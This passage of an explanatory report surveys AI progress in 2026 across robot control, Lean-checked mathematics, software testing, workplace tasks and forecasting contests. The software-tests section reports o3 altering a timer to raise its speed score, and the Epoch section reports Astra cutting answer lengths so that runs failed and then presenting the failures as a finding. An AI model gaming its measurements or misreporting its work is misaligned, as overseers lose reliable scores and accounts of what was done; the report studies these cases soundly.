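| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many stages | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** |

Astra did best where the robot had to understand what somebody wanted. In 60% of trials, it arranged number blocks to make the largest possible number, while no robot model exceeded 5%. But it never inserted test tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick the right tile but never completed the required play, whereas the best robot model succeeded in 90% of trials. The ranking was slightly unfair to the robot models because Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring.

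Astra could interpret the tasks but lacked fine control, the opposite of the specialised models, which had learned to move well from robot data but could interpret little outside it. Showing Astra how to do a task didn't help either. In 340 matched trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when it had pictures and positions from one successful demonstration, and to 12.9% when it had a description in words. It may have copied positions that were right only for the demonstrated layout. Zhang and colleagues also began tests on real arms, but stopped after Astra repeatedly sent commands for unsafe movements and damaged the equipment.

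Zeng and colleagues tried to find out whether Astra could learn from its own experience on a real robot. They gave it two arms with simple grippers and 12 tasks, such as picking up a key, standing up a fallen bottle and moving bread with tongs. No one trained Astra on this robot or these tasks, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. Only the information it received before each decision changed. The researchers compared three arrangements:

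1. Astra saw only the instruction, the current images and the robot's current state. It succeeded in 2 of 36 trials.
2. It also received a record of its previous actions and their results. It succeeded in 19 of 36.
3. The full system, called LEXP, added a planner that divided the task into parts and a module that wrote down lessons for later use. It succeeded in 23 of 36.

The jump from 2 to 19 is too large to be luck, but the starting point was extremely low because a robot that can't remember its last attempt will often repeat it. The extra four successes with LEXP could easily be chance. The stored lessons may still be useful, since on three of the tasks LEXP succeeded in 7 of 9 trials with them and 3 of 9 without them. The recordings show how one lesson worked. In its first bread-moving session, Astra took 333 seconds to realise that it needed a better view of the tips of the tongs. In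 the next two sessions, it got that view in less than 90 seconds by using the camera on its free wrist.

LEXP weakens the claim that a robot needs data for each specific task. Without any demonstrations, Astra picked up the key in all three trials and moved the bread in all three. The result is weaker evidence on whether robots need data on handling objects in general. According to Vedder, OpenAI had trained Astra on first-person film and teleoperation recordings. If so, it had learned from many examples of hands and grippers at work, though not from examples of these tasks on this robot. Other general models did much worse. With the same record of past actions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 11 of 36 trials and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 in none.

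Astra failed all nine attempts to fold a towel in half and all nine attempts to sweep debris into a dustpan, regardless of the information it was given. Both tasks require two arms to work together, and the towel is also soft. But in another 2026 study, by Mengzhao Jia and colleagues, Astra could also write programs to control the arms, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which covered five tasks including towel folding. The results may differ because of the programs, the towel or the definition of success. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reasonably calls the early studies of Astra a partial account, since each used its own tasks and software.

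*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison on real hardware, covering nine general models, some at several settings, on six tasks with 20 trials each. A model could make at most 40 movements per trial and received partial credit for each stage it reached. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, followed by Opus 5.5 at 48.3%. Most scores come from tasks the robot started well but didn't finish.

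One task was to stack bowls too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch the thin rim. After a successful pinch, the gripper's reading looked the same as if it had closed on nothing. The better models lifted the bowl to check whether they were holding it, and completed the task in at least 70% of trials. The weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding securely, and completed the task in at most a quarter of trials. Touch sensors would have made the check unnecessary. No model could reliably stand up bottles lying near the limit of the arms' reach. In 180 trials, the models stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two.

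Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. It can't keep doubling for long, because one more doubling would bring it to almost 100%. Leet and colleagues had Astra grade the videos, including its own, and counted a stage as complete even if the robot later undid it. Both choices could inflate the scores, but neither would easily explain such a large improvement between models.

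### Speed, cost and paid work

These general models are still slow. The fastest version of Astra completed 54 stages an hour, where a stage might be putting one object into a safe. Computing cost $4.51 a stage, or about $245 an hour. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost only $0.38 a stage but took more than four minutes for each. Gemini 4 Argon spent so long processing between movements that the robot's motors sometimes overheated from holding the arms up. Both price and speed are improving quickly. In July the cheapest stage cost $2.36 and the best speed was 12 stages an hour.

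Specialised robots in commercial use are far ahead of this. Ambi's machines sort and stack parcels in warehouses and postal facilities. If their 22 years of data represent running time, and they sorted 100 million parcels in that time, each machine handles roughly 500 parcels an hour. Goldberg writes that the machines run on their own but drop a parcel a few times an hour, when people help out. At that rate, they drop fewer than one parcel in a hundred. These figures come from the company's co-founder, but they cover years of commercial use, so they are better evidence than a demonstration.

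Parcel sorting suits robots because it avoids most of the difficulties of handling a shirt. The robot has to get each parcel to the right place, and failure is easy to define as a dropped or misplaced parcel. Many warehouse robots also use suction cups instead of fingers. Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction cups developed together, until suction became the easiest way to grab a soft parcel. Shippers changed the object to suit the machine, much as banks once changed the cheque. Clothes and kitchens are harder to adapt in this way.

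In factories, robots that learn skills compete with robots that repeat stored movements, and the hardware has changed less than the software. The standard robot hand still has two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. His former company Rethink Robotics sold factories thousands of robots with two-finger grippers or suction cups. According to Zhu, no humanoid robot had reached rapid, large-scale deployment by June 2026, though Nvidia's latest model could learn complex industrial procedures from a few dozen demonstrations.

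Homes are harder still, since every kitchen is different and nobody is on hand to step in when the robot fails. But Dream Labs regards consumers as the better first market because, unlike businesses, they don't compare a robot with a worker on cost, speed and reliability. Its example is the Microduck, a $399 walking robot that waddles and roller-skates. Dream Labs says the robot's main job is to be delightful, and the software company Hugging Face sold more than 10,000 of them in four days. Dream Labs offers Dream-1 from $3 an hour, far below a worker's wage in a rich country, but hasn't published how many shirts it folds an hour.

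## Mathematics and software: answers a machine can check

Robots lack recorded examples of everyday tasks, and a famous open problem in mathematics has no example solutions. But it has an exact goal, a valid proof that the statement is true or that it is false. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems, which they could not have done if a task had to be both formalisable and rich in data. They succeeded partly because a computer that can check answers can also help produce training examples.

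### Learning Go without human games

Google DeepMind's first successful Go program, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2017, started with only the rules and random weights. Its network took in a board position and produced a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of who would win. Training repeated a cycle:

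1. In each position, the program looked ahead along 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rated highly. This search gave a better set of move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess.
2. The program chose a move using π and continued against itself until the game ended.
3. The rules determined the winner. Each position in the game received a result z, which was 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
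4. The training program adjusted the weights to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is large if the network misjudged who would win. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.)

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network on games between human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse.

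Go suits this method because it is easy to simulate and score, and because self-play keeps the difficulty at a useful level. An opponent of equal strength wins about half the games, so the program always has both wins and losses to learn from. A program that tries to prove a hard theorem may fail every time and have no successes to learn from. Mathematics also has no built-in scorer, since mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for other mathematicians to judge. OpenAI tried a model on ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that the correctness of such proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

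### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write both a mathematical statement and its proof. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. The author enters the statement. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then there is a whole number c such that m + n = c + c. Lean displays this as the goal.
2. The author proposes c = a + b. Lean replaces the goal with a more specific one, (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).
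3. The author cites a rule from Lean's library that allows numbers to be added in any order. Lean applies it, finds that the two sides match, and reports that no goals remain.

If the author had proposed c = a × b in the second step, the new goal would have been false for most numbers, and every attempt to finish the proof would have produced an error in Lean.

A small program called the kernel then rechecks the finished proof against the basic rules of logic. The check is the same whether an expert wrote a step or a language model guessed it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, because if its author defined "even" incorrectly, Lean would correctly certify a theorem about something else. Lean also lets authors leave a gap in a proof and fill it later, so readers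 need to confirm that the final version assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. Lean can list the assumptions for them.

### Learning from the verdicts

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, used Lean much as AlphaGo Zero had used the rules of Go. A language model first translated many problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Mistranslated problems were still useful, because AlphaProof could practise on the resulting statements. The system then proposed steps, Lean returned a new goal or an error, and a search followed the most promising lines. Each completed proof became a training example. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, which gave the pair a silver-medal score.

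For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem and trained on those first. This helps because a checker can only reward proofs that the system finds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt produces a correct proof, is one in 10,000, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof. Lean will identify it, and training can make similar proofs more likely. If p is one in a trillion, the chance that the same number of attempts includes a correct proof is about one in ten million. Solving easier variants of the problem can raise p until success becomes realistic.

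Large language models have a better starting point because their training text includes a great deal of human mathematics. With that start, a checker can replace examples of the solution itself and many worked solutions to similar problems, but nobody has shown that it could replace everything these models learned from people. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human examples, but the rules of Go fit on a page.

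### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes in a list of numbers and calculates a new list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian describes how the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible nearby, meaning no two inputs close to that point give the same output. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

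On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and calculates these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample takes two short calculations. The first shows that the Jacobian is −2 everywhere, and the second shows that two different inputs give the same output. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. The conjecture is therefore false for three or more numbers, but it remains open for two. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result in Isabelle,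 another proof language, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

Finding the example was far harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new, called the check extremely quick but thought brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Three polynomials of this size have at most 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, but their Jacobian can have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel out. Fast checking alone therefore cannot explain the discovery, because something also had to direct the search towards a tiny part of the possibilities.

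Tao also explained why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial, which has one root, by a quadratic, which has two, gives a product with three roots. Any of the three could have come from the linear factor, so three pairs of factors lead to the same product. But if you know roughly where the linear factor's root was, and it was not also a root of the quadratic, you can tell which one it is, so multiplication is reversible near that pair of factors but not overall. The remaining difficulty was to describe a suitable set of factors with just three coordinates. Tao showed by calculation that this was possible, but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

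### The local smoothing conjecture

A proof can be much harder to check than a counterexample, because a mistake on any page may invalidate it. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which states that waves can focus intensely at a point only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated. It implies two other famous conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

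Human mathematicians had proved parts of this. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. An OpenAI model proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The proof's main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed.

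Lean may have played no part in finding the proof, because the model had first written it in ordinary mathematical language. Lean's clearest contribution was to make the proof trustworthy within a day, without waiting for experts to read it. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI still relied on people to check that proof, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By August the company was routinely publishing Lean versions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of ten results, all on problems that had been open for at least a decade.

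OpenAI announced two other results along with local smoothing. In one, a model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, and Lean confirmed this too. The other was a proof in particle physics about the equations that describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. It went to expert reviewers, including winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Checking takes longer when no one has prepared a formal version.

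### What software tests catch

Programmers have a simpler kind of checker, the test, which is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. Public code also provides plenty of training data. A project's history may contain a bug report, the code before the repair, and tests that failed before the repair and passed afterwards. A training program can give a model the old code and the bug report, let it edit the files, and then run the tests. This produces a result in minutes, whereas an investor may wait years for an uncertain one.

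Passing a test shows only that the code works in the cases the test covers. Suppose a function has to split a bill evenly, in whole cents, and the only test checks that 900 cents split between three people comes to 300 each. A function that divides and drops the remainder will pass, but for a bill of 1,000 cents it will charge each person 333 and leave one cent unpaid. More tests would catch this, but tests usually can't show whether code is easy to read or repeats something the project already has.

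Training against tests can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the tests. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program faster, had altered the timer that measured the program's speed. This improved the model's score without making the program faster.

Proof languages offer a stronger check because they can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Such proofs used to be extremely expensive. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, where proving 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects AI to make this much cheaper, after which the hard part will be writing the right specification. For instance, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program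 that deletes the whole list meets it, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

### Longer tasks, and what maintainers accept

METR measures progress in software by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its researchers time people on a range of tasks, have AI models attempt the same ones, and fit a curve such as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would be about eight hours by December 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take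 a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept up with the trend. Researchers have also had to make longer tests. METR and the research institute Epoch AI built one called MirrorCode, which Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses.

A time horizon mostly describes tasks a computer can score. METR has also asked open-source maintainers what they think of the results. In a small study from August 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests in 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use without further work. Common faults were poor code quality and missing tests and documentation.

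For a larger study in March 2026, maintainers reviewed code by several models that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. The maintainers were strict, and also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected about half of the models' code. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed, but the studies still show that test scores can greatly overstate how much of the code is usable.

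### Work that people have to grade

Epoch AI has tried to find out how well models do its own work, much of which has no automatic check. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes one attempt, in which an AI agent moved part of an article to a website but handled the footnotes badly.

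A larger study followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch's staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

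The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) caution in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Every step of the experiment had run as instructed, so an automatic test of the code might well have missed the mistake.

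In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes it harder to replace the human graders with AI, since a model trained on such judgements would learn to repeat its own faults.

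GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmarks evidently miss much of what Epoch's staff care about. Fable's score had risen by 17 points in about a month. If the tasks and grading were comparable, AI is also improving quickly at work that no machine can score, though it hasn't reached the required standard.

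Epoch's standard is demanding in that the models couldn't revise a first draft after comments from a colleague, as human employees usually can. The study is also small and covers a single organisation. The Remote Labor Index, which covers paid freelance projects in many fields, gave even lower results. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026. Those tests predate the autumn's models. The researchers have already removed basic chart-making from Epoch's study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

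### Solving a problem and understanding it

Mathematicians have complained that even a correct, checked answer can fail to improve understanding. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because people could do it only by developing new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until they could be taught to students. The medallists fear that a large number of quick answers will disrupt this process, and that AI companies announce results too hastily to explain them or credit earlier work.

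Days earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that the proof had a Lean certificate, which confirms that a proof is correct but not where its idea came from. It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this.

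The declaration exposes a weakness in written goals. "Prove or refute this conjecture" is exact, and for a long time it also worked as a substitute for the goal of gaining insight, which nobody could define exactly. That substitute became unreliable once a machine could prove or refute a conjecture by a different route. Mathematicians could add requirements that a computer can check, such as a shorter proof, but no one has an exact test for whether a proof gives its readers insight. This hardly matters to an engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true may still have most of the work to do after the written goal is met.

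Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he argued that interpreting what AI produces may likewise take "a village of mathematicians". OpenAI has since moved some way towards this view. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called its October proofs a form of raw research data and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

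The time such interpretation takes varies widely. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that completed work he had begun in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but he found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning opaque and expected to need time to digest the proof. Interpreting the Jacobian counterexample took much less time. Tao published his explanation the day after the announcement, and disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. AI therefore helped with the understanding as well as the answer, though Tao decided which parts still needed explaining.

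## Forecasting public events

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed even about how the cold war was going. He began to collect predictions that he could later check against events. The specialists did barely better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters. Political and economic judgement is a typical open-ended task, but his method gave part of it a written goal. By 2026 AI systems were about as good as the best people at the questions used in forecasting contests.

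### From an open question to a score

"Is OpenAI about to go public?" is too vague to score, because two people could disagree about the answer even afterwards. A contest organiser has to settle four things:

1. **The wording.** Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the document that a company submits to the American financial regulator before it first sells shares to the public.
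2. **The closing date.** The filing had to come before 15 March 2026.
3. **The rule for settling it.** The organiser says which source decides the answer and covers awkward cases, such as a newspaper report of a confidential filing.
4. **The scoring rule.** Forecasters give probabilities, and a formula turns each probability and outcome into a number.

The new question is narrower than the old one. Its answer would show only whether OpenAI had filed a document by a certain day, not whether its finances were sound.

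The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the penalty is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average penalty over all the questions, so lower is better. Suppose that two people forecast the same four events:

| Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Penalty | Bold forecaster | Penalty |
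|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Happened | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.095** | | **0.204** |

The bold forecaster was closer on three questions out of four but has the worse score, because one confident mistake adds a lot to the score when errors are squared. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

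The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true probability is q but announces p, the penalty to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. The second term depends only on the event. Even a perfect forecast of a coin toss scores 0.25, so Brier scores are hard to compare unless they come from the same questions.

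### How AI forecasting systems work

Most AI forecasters consist of an ordinary large language model and a "scaffold", which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that leads the model through a long process of research. A typical system does roughly this:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news and data on each, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
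2. It asks one or more models for a probability, several times over.
3. It combines the answers, usually by taking the average or the median.
4. It may adjust the result. If events that the system rated 90% likely have happened only 80% of the time, its developer can move such forecasts closer to 50%.

Metaculus has published the instructions it gives its own bots for the second step. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly.

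Averaging helps because separate estimates make partly different mistakes. If each of n estimates has a typical error σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five estimates are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.7 points, and adding more estimates cannot bring this below 7.1. Developers therefore look for models that disagree. The maker of one successful bot included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models.

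Forecasting has a written goal but no complete written procedure, because nobody has written down how to weigh the evidence. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living, but he now thinks this tacit knowledge matters less than he had believed. People often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, but contest results support his new view.

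### Bots against professionals

Developers can test a model on past questions whose answers are known, but a good score is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the outcomes may have been in the model's training data. A prospective test avoids this problem by recording every forecast before anyone knows the answer. Metaculus has run such tests comparing AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024.

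In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals forecast 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that no bot could copy them. It formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

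Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the bots receive

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for every season with a professional team:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
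| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 20 points means that where the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the professionals would have given it 50.1%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. About 99 questions are too few to rule out a modest lead, so this does not prove that the teams are equal. The spring result was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4 points.

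The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. The bots did better as a team partly because averaging improved their forecasts. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots undid the gain, and a team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.08.

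In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A few weeks earlier, De Neufville had described such placings as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Outside first and second place, a rank among all entrants can also overstate a bot's skill, because most people answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3% of about 1,130 people but in the bottom half of the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

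### ForecastBench and the market price

The other main contest is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from series of data, such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the superforecasters led clearly, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

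By July 2026 AI had closed the gap with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench now publishes its results as an index, (1 − √B) × 100, where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

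Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the two sides answered different questions, and the adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though they normally do better in teams. ForecastBench does use the median of their forecasts, so they benefit from averaging but not from discussion. The Metaculus results largely avoid the first objection because both teams answer the same questions in the same season. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

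A further objection is that AI systems may be copying the market price. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is itself a good forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. Without the price, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on the index, hardly better than answering 50% to every question. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by repeating it unchanged.

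Two entries appeared to improve on the market. The superforecasters' average penalty was 0.017 lower than the market's, and the top AI system, from the company Cassi, had an average penalty 0.022 lower. Neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested, but other people had singled out both before Dominus's analysis, so it is reasonable to judge them separately. Copying market prices therefore explains much of what ordinary models achieve on these questions, but probably not the best system's performance. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

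The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and it did only as well as the market. Its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. They were right, but on a single decision a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, so it takes many decisions to tell whether forecasters are skilled or merely bold.

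### What the contests leave out

Contest entrants receive a finished question, but a government or company first has to work out what to ask. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision-makers and warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming "a parlor game". Harford thinks much of the value lies in the process, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, which a number from a machine doesn't do. Supporters of AI forecasting reply that its low cost changes what people can ask. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville agrees that a single probability is of little use to someone making a decision, but he expects AI to explore many alternatives and explain what would make each more likely. AI systems already write their own sub-questions,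 but they still start from a main question that a person chose.

The questions also settle within weeks or months. Preseen publishes a probability that the Nasdaq share index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030, but if no such fall happens, nobody can score the forecast until then. By that time the company will have replaced the system that made it. Human forecasters face the same delay, so we can infer little about who is better at long questions from the evidence of parity on short ones.

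The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment points out that the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can draw on long records for both. Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them almost settled.

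Progress in AI has few useful precedents, and forecasters have predicted it badly. In the early summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that settles one of them, which gives the forecast a Brier penalty of 0.90. One miss proves little, since 5% of events with a 5% probability should happen, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts he mentions don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem. Giving extra weight to the status quo is good advice on most questions, but it will mislead people and machines when change is unusually fast. Some economists doubt that events without precedent have meaningful probabilities at all.

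Finally, forecasting contests mostly cover events that the forecaster cannot influence. But if a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there".

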